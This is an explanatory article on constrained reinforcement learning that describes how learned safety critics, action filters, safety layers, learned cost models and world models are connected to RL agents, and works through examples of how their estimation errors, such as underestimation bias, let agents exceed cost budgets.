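# Learned safety models in constrained reinforcement learning: how they are added, how they fail and how they are tested

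## What constrained reinforcement learning is and where safety models enter

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a second quantity, cost, within a limit. Reward measures how well the agent does its task, and cost measures harm, such as collisions, overheating in a chemical plant or toxic text from a language model, or the use of a scarce resource. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer has to include any penalty for damage in the reward. In the constrained version, the designer sets how much damage is tolerable, and the learning algorithm works out the trade-off. In many applications, nobody can write the cost as a formula or measure it in time to act on it, so a second learned model has to predict it. The agent's safety then depends partly on that model's accuracy.

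Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty, came out of operations research in the 1950s, and Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained MDPs in 1999. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier and parallel approaches, including worst-case guarantees in the 1990s and limits on the probability of failure in the 2000s. The algorithm Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) brought constraints to deep neural networks in 2017. Two years later, researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard formalism. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt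 and extended the suite after its underlying software had stopped receiving updates.

### A car, a goal and some hazards

In one Safety Gym task, a simulated car has to reach a goal. The car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. At every step, the agent controlling the car receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, which consists of readings from motion sensors and a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects. The agent responds with an *action*, two numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the wheels. The simulator then returns a *reward*, which is positive if the car has moved towards the goal and negative if it has moved away, with a bonus on arrival. After the car arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere, and the car continues until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

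*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a version of the task with eight hazards scattered over the floor. The hazards are circles on the ground that the car can drive through, and the shortest route to the goal often crosses them. Each step inside a hazard adds a *cost* of 1. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, which keeps the agent from memorising a safe route.

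The agent's learned rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π, usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs some idea of what follows from a state as well as what happens in it. The *value function* supplies this: it gives the reward that the policy can expect to collect from a given state onwards,

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

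where E means the average over chance and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value. Nobody knows the value function in advance, so the algorithm trains a second network, a *critic*, to estimate it from experience.

Costs get the same treatment. As *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it formally, one replaces the reward with the cost and keeps the definitions. A cost critic typically estimates

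Q_C(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting in state s with action a.

If the car is speeding towards a nearby hazard, the cost at this step is zero whatever it does, but Q_C is high for full speed and low for braking. Training commonly moves each estimate towards the cost just observed plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step. The critic therefore learns partly from its own predictions, and an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

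Discounting also changes the scale of the cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that the usual implementations train their critics on discounted costs, while evaluation sums undiscounted ones. A car that spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, spread evenly over the episode, has a total cost of 25, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost from the start is only about 2.5.

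### The cost budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) collects these pieces into one problem: states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, a reward, one or more costs, and for each cost a limit d, the *cost budget*. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

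Theorists usually discount both rewards and costs, but Ray and colleagues add them up over an episode without discounting. They set the cost limit d to 25, so the car may spend an average of 25 steps per episode, or 2.5% of its time, inside hazards.

Most of the difficulty arises because the budget limits only the mean cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

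Such a policy can be the correct solution rather than a failure of training. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent chooses repeatedly between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the sequence. If expected damage must not exceed c, an optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6, damage averages 5, and about a third of episodes exceed 5. A policy that goes left five times and then right earns the same average reward and never exceeds 5, but it ranks no higher under the expected-cost constraint.

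Trained agents show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with a simpler robot than the car. They tested each finished policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes. On the easiest task, CPO had a mean cost of 19, under the budget of 25, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. Those three exceeded the budget on both cost measures, with mean costs of 47 to 52. The CPO figures average only three training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but no policy in the comparison brought its worst episodes within budget.

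Some constraints are stricter than a limit on expected cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a constraint under which the agent must stay inside a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1−δ, for a small δ that the designer picks. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the total cost must stay within the limit with probability 1. A constraint can also apply at every step, which is necessary for a robot joint that one excessive torque would break. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits are hard to learn and that engineers often enforce them from outside the policy. Limiting expected cost remains the common choice in research, so a report that an agent "satisfied its safety constraint" usually means that it did so on average.

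### Cost as a price

Most algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit into a charge. They work with the Lagrangian form of the problem,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

which is the expected reward minus λ times the excess cost. The policy changes so as to raise L, and the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which may not fall below zero, changes so as to lower it. For any fixed λ the term λd is a constant that no action can affect, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays r − λc. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the "price" of violating the constraint. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard takes four steps inside it and gains the car 1 extra unit of reward. At λ = 0.2 the hazard costs 0.8 and the shortcut pays. At λ = 0.3 it costs 1.2 and the car does better to go round.

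The algorithm finds the price by adjusting it as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

with a small step size α. If the car averages 45 hazard steps against a budget of 25 and α is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the shortcut stops paying. Once the average drops below 25, λ drifts down again and the car can afford some risk. In practice the price may overshoot and oscillate.

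*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the suite, illustrates the advantage of a constraint over a fixed penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer who fixes the fine beforehand may set it so low that reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training starts, and that too severe a penalty can prevent the agent from learning anything.

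The multiplier λ converts cost into units of reward, so its value depends on the scale of the rewards. Tetteh and Fleming, who held λ fixed in their controller, used roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, where rewards ran to tens, and 20 to 30 for simulated running robots, where they ran to thousands. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the best λ recovers the solution of the original problem. Those conditions generally fail with neural networks, so the Lagrangian is then a sensible way to search for a policy within budget, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

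### Safety while the agent is still learning

In this scheme the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget. The car learns about hazards by driving into them, so a final policy that keeps to its budget may have violated it many times during training. Ray and colleagues therefore measure both the final policy's average cost per episode and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, a training run that kept to the budget on average would have a cost rate of 0.025.

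Ray and colleagues' results on the six car tasks illustrate the difference. They compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm with no constraint, with a version that added a Lagrange multiplier. By the end of training, the constrained version's over-budget cost was 0.4% of plain PPO's, but its cost rate over the whole of training was still about 24% of plain PPO's. It earned 37% of the return. The 24% includes cost that the budget allows, so it does not measure violations directly. The rate can also obscure violations, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, because large swings in cost can average out to the same figure as steady behaviour.

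Unsafe actions during training hurt no one in a simulator, but they could hurt people working near a factory robot arm that starts by flailing at random, an example OpenAI gives. For such settings, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require every policy used during training to meet the budget, from the first episode onwards. They observe that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once learning has converged. Their proof assumes a rough model of how the system moves, a known bound on that model's error, and at least one policy that would be safe under any behaviour within the bound. Some prior knowledge is necessary because nobody could otherwise certify even the first action. The guarantee still concerns expected cost, so a single episode may exceed the budget.

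### Why the agent needs a model of its cost

The learner needs to predict cost even though the simulator counts the car's hazard steps without error. Safety Gym returns the cost with the next observation, after the car has moved. At speed, the car may have to start braking well before it crosses the edge of a hazard, while the measured cost is still zero. The cost critic provides the needed prediction. It is the simplest case of a *safety model*, which is any learned component, separate from the policy, that predicts cost or danger or corrects actions. A critic that estimates the future cost or the probability of failure after an action is a *safety critic*. Prediction is even more necessary for a *safety filter*, a component between policy and environment that may replace an action before it takes effect, because the filter has to evaluate the action before any cost can be measured.

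Outside the simulator, the cost signal may be missing. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, which must be checked by a learned function because the system is too complex for an accurate formula. For example, an electric car's energy use is easy to add up and compare with the charge in its battery. Whether the car is driving considerately near cyclists is hard to capture in a formula, though a person watching could probably tell.

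People's judgements can then replace the formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) covers the case where the reward is known but the cost is not. An observer labels selected stretches of behaviour as the agent trains. Labelling every state would take a lot of work, so the observer judges longer stretches instead, and the method treats learning the cost as classification with noisy labels. Noise is hard to avoid because a drive that ends badly also contains many harmless steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the threshold as well as the cost function, because a designer may know neither. A *cost model* is a safety model trained on labels or comparisons to score the harm of a step, a trajectory or a text.

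Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argued that it only moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost, since a badly specified cost can also produce a dangerous agent. This objection applies directly to learned safety models. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human data work for costs too, and that a learned prohibition should carry over between tasks better than a learned goal, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. The second claim was a conjecture that the benchmark did not test. It is plausible for the rule itself, but much less certain for a neural network that approximates the rule and was trained only on certain robots in certain rooms.

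A safety model's output can enter the penalty, guide the policy's updates or override an action, and its errors can affect the agent's behaviour through any of these connections. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a safety model and the data it receives in use, as when the car improves and reaches speeds and corners of the floor that earlier policies never tried. *Training instability* arises when the policy, multiplier and safety model keep changing in response to one another, so that cost swings around the budget or the agent stops attempting its task. *Interface mismatch* occurs when the safety model and the learner use different definitions of the same signal, as when a critic's discounted estimate of 2.5 is compared with a budget of 25 undiscounted steps.

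Ray and colleagues had already mentioned a version of each fault in 2019. They named distributional shift as a key issue for safety, warned about oscillating costs, and noted that methods which correct actions can be sensitive to how the designer encodes those actions. Their experiments did not isolate any of the three and left out the learned failure predictor originally used with CPO. The evidence since then comes from proofs that bound the effect of a model's errors, simulations where researchers can compare predicted and true costs, language models trained against learned scores of harm, and physical robots. Researchers can look for the same faults before full-scale training by testing the safety model alone or doing short trial runs.

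## How a learned safety model is connected to the agent

A learned safety model can discourage dangerous actions during policy updates, or act as a safety filter that blocks or alters proposed actions before the agent executes them. It can also supply the cost signal or a simulation in which the agent tries out actions. The effect of a wrong prediction depends on where the model is connected. An error in the policy update shifts the policy over many rounds of training, during which measured costs may expose it, whereas a safety filter's error reaches the environment at the next step.

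### A safety critic in the policy's objective

The car's cost critic receives a state and an action and returns the estimate Q_C(s, a). After a step that cost c and led to state s′, the *Bellman update* moves this estimate towards the target

y = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. If the car incurs no cost at this step but the critic expects a cost of 4 from the next one, the target with γ = 0.99 is 3.96.

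If the agent has never tried a′ in s′, the critic has to extrapolate, and an estimate that is too low also lowers the estimates for earlier states. The policy adds to this error because it favours actions with low estimated cost, and some of those estimates are low only because the critic is wrong. The critic then predicts less cost than actually follows, which is called *underestimation*.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately bias the critic the other way. Their environments return only a failure signal, which is 1 when the agent has failed and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The expected total cost of an episode is then the probability of failing in it, and the cost budget, which they write χ, is the highest failure probability that the designer will accept. They train the critic by minimising

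α · (E_log[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ E_log[(Q_C(s, a) − y)²].

E_log averages over the actions in the log of past experience, and E_π averages over the actions the current policy would take in the same states. The squared term is the ordinary Bellman update. The first term, with weight α, pushes the critic's estimates up for the policy's actions and down for logged actions.

A little calculus shows how large the bias is. If the critic could set every estimate independently, the minimum would lie at

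Q_C(s, a) = y + α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where β(a|s) is the share of action a among the logged actions in state s. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an action that the policy takes 20% more often than the log does gets an estimate 0.1 above its target. One that it takes 20% less often gets an estimate 0.1 below. The critic is therefore conservative on average over what the policy does, but it can still be too optimistic about a particular action. If policy and log agree exactly, the bias disappears.

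The learner puts the critic's output where the measured cost would otherwise go. In its simplest form, it changes the policy to raise

E[A_R(s, a) − λ(Q_C(s, a) − χ)],

where the *advantage* A_R is the extra reward that an action brings compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy. Its rule for the multiplier λ combines the failure rate measured in the last batch of episodes with the critic's estimates, so a critic that is too low can hold the price of risk down as well as misjudge individual actions.

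The same critic is also used to screen actions while the agent collects data. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes it executes the candidate with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the gap between χ and the recent failure rate, so it tightens as failures become more frequent. With χ = 3%, a recent failure rate of 1% and γ = 0.99, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. Neural networks are seldom that accurate, so in practice the rule probably works more as a preference for the lowest estimates than as a test of absolute risk. Choosing the lowest of many estimates also favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

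Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car crossed mazes with traps, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot walked. They compared it with methods including CPO, an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure, and a safety critic that used an ensemble of 20 networks instead of raised estimates. Over four training runs per method, the conservative critic reduced the rate of failure during training by up to 50% relative to earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures by the end, so the conservative critic's advantage was mainly that it got there sooner. A stricter χ reduced failures but slowed learning of the task.

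Failures continued even with χ set to 0, mainly because the critic is least accurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. Giving the car 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states beforehand reduced failures for every method, especially for the conservative critic.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the raised estimates. Experiments with α = 0.05 and α = 5 gave nearly the same performance, although the bias in the formula above differs a hundredfold between them. The method's proof shows that each new policy stays within χ with high probability, provided that the critic overestimates by enough. In the worst case, the required average overestimate exceeds 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), where δ is the limit on how far an update can move the policy. The experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which gives about 28,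 but the critic's output was capped at 1. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the simulations rather than the proof.

### Rejecting risky actions

Resampling turns a critic into a safety filter. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) made this the main connection between the critic and the agent. In its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), the agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or at low speed, and trains a safety critic. It then learns the harder target task while the critic screens its actions.

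The critic receives a state and an action and returns a discounted probability of failure. With I(s) equal to 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, its Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q(s′, a′)].

A failure state has value 1, and any other state has a value slightly below the average value of the states that could come next. The filter rejects an action if the action's value exceeds a failure threshold ε.

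With the default settings of γ_safe = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the filter rejects an action that makes failure certain in six steps, because its discounted value is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. At seven steps the value drops to about 0.08 and the filter accepts the action. Even with a perfectly accurate critic, the filter would therefore allow an action that makes a fall certain, provided the fall is at least seven steps away, and an episode on the four-legged robot lasts 500 steps. Setting ε to 0.1 thus does not limit the chance of failure in an episode to 10%.

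In the *pre-training phase*, the agent learns an easier version of the task with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards a policy for varied actions as well as for doing the task. Varied actions help produce the failures that training the critic requires. From time to time, the agent also collects episodes with the filter switched on. In these episodes, it picks actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, since those give the most information about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The learner keeps recent filtered episodes in a separate, smaller store and trains the critic on them. Older data would make the critic overestimate risk, because it would learn to associate a careful action with a crash that a reckless early policy caused afterwards.

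The implementation trains the critic on a different policy from the one in the proof. In the proof, the critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the *filtered* policy, as the agent does in use. According to an appendix, the Bellman target instead samples the future action a′ from the *unconstrained* policy, so the critic learns the risk of taking an action and then continuing without a filter. This choice is made because the critic's risk estimates are high for most actions early in training, and a filter based on them would reject many good ones. Suppose that the car can safely approach a hazard because the filter would stop it from driving in. The critic's estimate still includes the crashes that the unfiltered policy would have, so the filter may reject the approach. The error usually makes the filter too cautious, but the estimate it compares with ε is not the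 risk of the policy the agent follows.

In the *fine-tuning phase*, the agent starts the target task with the pre-trained policy. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest, favouring actions with a higher probability under the policy. If every action is above the threshold, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. On the simulated robots, these lowest-risk actions were typically stabilising movements, which prevented a fall but earned little reward for the rest of the episode. The learner also adds the critic's estimate to the policy's objective, with a separate Lagrange multiplier, so that the filter gradually rejects fewer of the policy's actions.

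Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks and counted failures during fine-tuning. In the first, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer detour. The SQRL agent fell in 1% of cases. It took the detour when the threshold ε was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when ε was 0.2. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with SAC and no safety critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than it had in practice. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it did the task better with plain SAC, and Srinivasan and colleagues describe the filtered policy there as sometimes too cautious.

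These figures exclude failures during pre-training. The method treats those failures as acceptable, but whether they are depends on the application. A simulated fall damages nothing, but a critic trained on simulated falls must still work on a real machine. The method's guarantee assumes that the critic is exact and that pre-training covered every state and action the agent meets later. The second assumption is less plausible when a robot runs a third faster than it did in pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues made that assumption only for the proof.

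### Correcting or overriding an action

Rejection works only if the policy proposes a safe action within a reasonable number of attempts. A filter can instead calculate a safe action directly. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) does this for physical systems in which a measurable quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre or the distance to a wall, must stay within a limit at every step.

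Their *safety layer* relies on a model of how the action changes this quantity over one step. If c̄(s) is its present value, the model predicts the next value as

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network receives the state and returns g(s), which contains one slope for each component of the action. The prediction can vary nonlinearly with the state, but for a given state it is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues trained the network before reinforcement learning began, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, by minimising the squared prediction error.

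The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal μ(s) whose predicted value is within the limit C. Because the prediction is linear, the answer takes a few arithmetic operations:

λ* = max(0, (g(s)ᵀμ(s) + c̄(s) − C) / (g(s)ᵀg(s))),

a* = μ(s) − λ* g(s).

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, λ* is 0 and the layer leaves the action unchanged. λ* is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new one for every action, whereas the multiplier in the policy's objective changes slowly over training.

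In an example with a single action component, the present value is 0.8, the slope is 0.5 and the limit is 1. If the policy proposes a = 1, the predicted value is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which exceeds the limit by 0.3. Then λ* = 0.3/0.5² = 1.2, and the executed action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which gives a predicted value of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

Suppose the true slope is 0.9. The executed action then produces 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.16, which breaks the limit even though the layer's arithmetic was correct. The layer still reduced the violation, since the original proposal would have produced 1.7, but staying within the limit required an action of at most about 0.22. The layer changes the proposal as little as it can, so every corrected action lands exactly on the predicted limit, and in this example any underestimate of the slope causes a violation.

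Dalal and colleagues tighten the limit to leave a margin. In one of their tasks, a ball has to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer starts to correct its movement outside the range 0.1 to 0.9. The margin also helps compensate for the model predicting only one step ahead. A spaceship that controls its thrust but not its velocity keeps drifting after the engines reverse, so a one-step prediction may come too late to stop it. The closed formula also assumes that only one limit binds at a time, so in a corner, where two walls are close, it corrects for only one of them. Dalal and colleagues saw no problem at corners in their tasks and suggest that one model could predict the smaller of the two distances.

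"Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" reports tests of the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with the ball and two with the spaceship. The agents learned with DDPG, an algorithm whose policy returns a single action for each state. In ten training runs per task, the agent with the safety layer never crossed a boundary. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation, and penalising the agent for approaching the walls did not prevent this at any of the six distances tested. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because each violation ended the episode and the other agents seldom got far enough to find the reward. These results are strong, but they come from smooth systems with few obstacles and a margin around each one.

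In this work, training the safety model on episodes in which the agent repeated a single random action lowered the model's prediction error but made the safety layer worse. This is probably because the layer needs accurate slopes, meaning how much the predicted value changes when the action changes, and these are hard to learn from data in which the action varies little. Testing only prediction error can therefore miss a model that predicts the next value well but is wrong about how to change it.

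Unlike a correction, which stays close to the action the policy proposed, an *override* discards that action and hands control to a backup policy designed only to avoid danger. The filter receives the state and the proposed action and compares the estimated risk with a threshold. If the risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action and keeps control until the system returns to a safe state. Dalal and colleagues describe this as common practice in industry, where a conservative hand-written controller takes over near the operating limits. This controller is usually less efficient than the learned policy, and they argue that a safety layer saves money by making takeovers rarer.

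The backup policy can also be learned. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a 2008 method that learned both a measure of how safe a plant's state was and a policy for returning it to normal. Leave No Trace, a 2017 robotics method, learned a policy for returning the robot to its starting position and used it whenever a learned value fell too low. Recovery RL, which was also tested on a physical robot, trains a safety critic and a recovery policy together. For a learned backup to work, the critic has to trigger the switch while recovery is still possible, and the backup policy has to choose suitable actions in states that the main policy has reached but that may have been rare in the backup's training.

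With either form of intervention, the learner has a proposed action and an executed action, and it has to store the correct one with the outcome.

### Learned costs and learned dynamics

Except for the cost model learned from labels on stretches of behaviour, the methods described so far take their signal of harm from the environment, such as a failure flag or a measured temperature. That cost model replaces the signal but still needs to know the budget. TraCeS (Low and Kumar, 2025) needs neither. It receives whole or partial trajectories, each labelled only as safe or unsafe, and must infer which steps made a trajectory unsafe.

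The safety model reads a trajectory step by step and estimates P_t, the probability that everything up to and including step t would earn the label "safe". The score of a step is the ratio

p_t = P_t / P_(t−1).

A score of 1 means the step did no harm. If a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.38, its score is 0.4. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability for the whole trajectory, so the model can learn the scores from the single label, as an ordinary classifier would. No score can exceed 1, which builds in the assumption that later good behaviour never makes up for earlier harm.

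The learner treats −log p_t as the cost of step t. The harmless step then has a cost of 0, and the step with a score of 0.4 has a cost of about 0.92. The budget is −log d, where d is the share of trajectories that should be safe. Low and Kumar set d to 0.9, which gives a budget of about 0.105. The problem now has the standard form, so the learner can use PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

Without discounting, an average total cost within this budget implies that the average estimated probability of safety is at least d. The method as formulated discounts costs, so this may not hold when costs come late. With γ = 0.99, the damaging step above adds only about 0.045 to the total if it happens at step 300. This is well within the budget, although the step cuts the estimated probability of safety by more than half.

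A step's cost in TraCeS also depends on what came before. The car's first second in a hazard hardly affects the label, but a step that takes the total past the hidden limit changes it from safe to unsafe. The model therefore keeps a running summary of the trajectory, and the policy and cost critic receive it along with the state. In Low and Kumar's plots, the inferred cost typically peaks as the true total reaches the limit of 25, and it is highest over the next five steps. Other harmful steps produce smaller peaks. The learned cost thus indicates which step changed the label rather than how much harm each step did.

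Low and Kumar first trained the model on existing data to about 95% accuracy. As the policy improved and produced new kinds of trajectories, they retrained the model on a mix of old and new labels, requesting new ones mainly where the model was uncertain. They report policies that were safe on all 12 simulated tasks, on average over eight training runs, though sometimes by a thin margin. For example, a two-legged walker had a mean cost of 24.1 against the hidden budget of 25, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs, so some runs probably exceeded the budget.

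The agent with a learned safety model generally earned less reward than one that knew the true cost and budget. The loss was about 7% or less on four tasks in which a robot had to circle within boundaries, 18% on the walker and 21% on a running robot called HalfCheetah. On a one-legged hopper, it did better than the fully informed agent, which had gone over budget.

A simpler model, trained to learn a cost for each step and a budget separately, did much worse on some tasks, with a mean cost of about 100 on HalfCheetah and 284 on the hopper. Labels alone cannot determine both quantities, because the predicted labels stay the same if the budget and the total cost of every trajectory rise by the same amount.

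The labels in these experiments came from a script that applied the true rule without error. On the eight tasks with published counts in the main comparison, the method used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled trajectories. Collecting that many labels from people would be expensive, and some would be wrong. Cost models for text play a similar role in language-model training.

A safety model can also predict what the environment will do. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) train a *world model*, a set of networks that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts the next state from the action. Other networks predict the reward and cost for each state. The agent can then test a sequence of actions in the model before taking any of them.

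In the planning version, the agent generates many candidate action sequences at every step, some at random and some from its policy, and runs each through the world model. It estimates the total reward and the cost of each sequence, scaling the cost over the planned steps up to the length of a full episode. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, the agent keeps the ones with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, it keeps the sequences with the lowest cost. It then generates new candidates similar to those it kept, repeats the process several times, and executes the first action of the final plan.

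The scaling avoids relying on a cost critic for the distant future, but it magnifies small errors. If a plan covered 15 steps of a 1,000-step episode, an error of 0.1 in its predicted cost would become an error of nearly 7 for the episode, more than a quarter of a budget of 25. The planner also searches for action sequences that look safe and rewarding, and some may look safe only because the world model is wrong, much as a policy can exploit an optimistic critic.

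Planning at every step takes time, so a second version uses the world model only for training. It starts from states that the agent has actually visited, simulates 15 steps ahead and updates the policy on the predicted rewards and costs with a Lagrangian penalty. The resulting policy can act without planning. A third version adds a Lagrange multiplier to the planner and adjusts it according to the cost of real episodes. This gives it some protection against a bad world model, because real collisions increase the penalty on risk even if the model failed to predict them. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some in which the agent receives only camera images.

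Designers often combine these connections. The conservative critic and SQRL's critic each penalise the policy and screen its actions. This is efficient, but the penalty and the filter then share the same errors. If the critic underestimates the risk of an action, the policy learns to propose it and the filter allows it.

| Connection | What the safety model receives and returns | What the learner or agent does with it | What has to be right |
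|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic in the objective (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | Receives a state and an action; returns expected future cost or probability of failure | Subtracts the estimate, times λ, from the policy's objective | Estimates for the actions that the current policy prefers, in the same units as the budget |
| Rejection of risky actions (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Receives a state and a proposed action; returns a discounted probability of failure | Draws another action if the value exceeds the threshold, or takes the least risky candidate | The ranking of actions and their values near the threshold; a discount that looks far enough ahead; at least one safe candidate |
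| Correction or override (Dalal and colleagues) | Correction: receives a state; returns the slopes that determine the nearest safe action. Override: receives a state and a proposed action; returns a risk estimate | Executes the corrected action, or lets a backup policy choose | The effect of changing the action, and a sufficient margin; for an override, the moment of switching and the backup policy's competence |
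| Learned costs and dynamics (Low and Kumar; Huang and colleagues) | Learned cost: receives a trajectory; returns a cost for each step. World model: receives observations and actions; returns predicted states, rewards and costs | Trains on the learned costs, or plans and trains on imagined trajectories | The labels and the assignment of blame; predictions that stay accurate over several steps and for new behaviour |

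## What theory proves when the safety model is wrong

A cost critic whose estimates are right on average for every action can still underestimate cost in use, because the learner picks the actions with the lowest estimates. Several proofs show how such errors arise and grow over a long episode. Most give upper bounds on the damage rather than forecasts, and with realistic settings the bounds are often too loose to serve as numerical estimates.

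### The minimum of noisy estimates

Suppose a critic's estimate for each action a is the true cost Q(a) plus an error e(a) that averages zero. The smallest estimate cannot exceed the estimate for any particular action b, so

min_a [Q(a) + e(a)] ≤ Q(b) + e(b).

Averaging over the errors leaves Q(b) on the right. This holds for every b, including the action with the lowest true cost, and therefore

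E[min_a (Q(a) + e(a))] ≤ min_a Q(a).

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* takes this result from a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz. In the familiar version, which concerns rewards, the learner takes a maximum and its estimates come out too high.

Suppose two actions have the same true cost, and each cost estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The smaller estimate is 2 too high only if both are too high, which has probability ¼. Otherwise, it is 2 too low. Its average error is therefore ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, although each estimate has an average error of zero.

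In Q-learning, the critic's target uses the best next action, so for costs it is c + γ min Q_C(s′, a′). The loss of 1 then recurs at every Bellman update, or *backup*. If every step costs 1 whatever the agent does and γ is 0.9, the true discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A critic that starts at 10 drops on average to 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 9.1 after one backup, to 8.29 after two and to about 4.1 after ten. It settles at 1, the solution of Q = 1 + 0.9(Q − 1). With a discounted budget of 5, the agent would appear to use a fifth of its budget when it was actually using twice the budget. In general, an average loss of b per backup grows into an error of γb/(1 − γ).

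The example assumes that errors are independent between actions and redrawn at every backup, and that the learner averages over many backups. If the two estimates always have the same error, the bias disappears. If one action truly costs g more than the other, the loss per backup shrinks to 1 − g/4 and reaches zero at g = 4. If the errors stay fixed, the estimate converges to −8 in three cases out of four and to 28 in the fourth. The average is still 1, but no individual critic ends up near it. Neural networks tend to make similar errors for similar actions and to keep them over many updates, so the calculation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The bias grows with the number of actions. With three equally costly actions, the loss per backup is 1.5 and the estimate settles at −3.5, which is impossible for a cost that is never negative.

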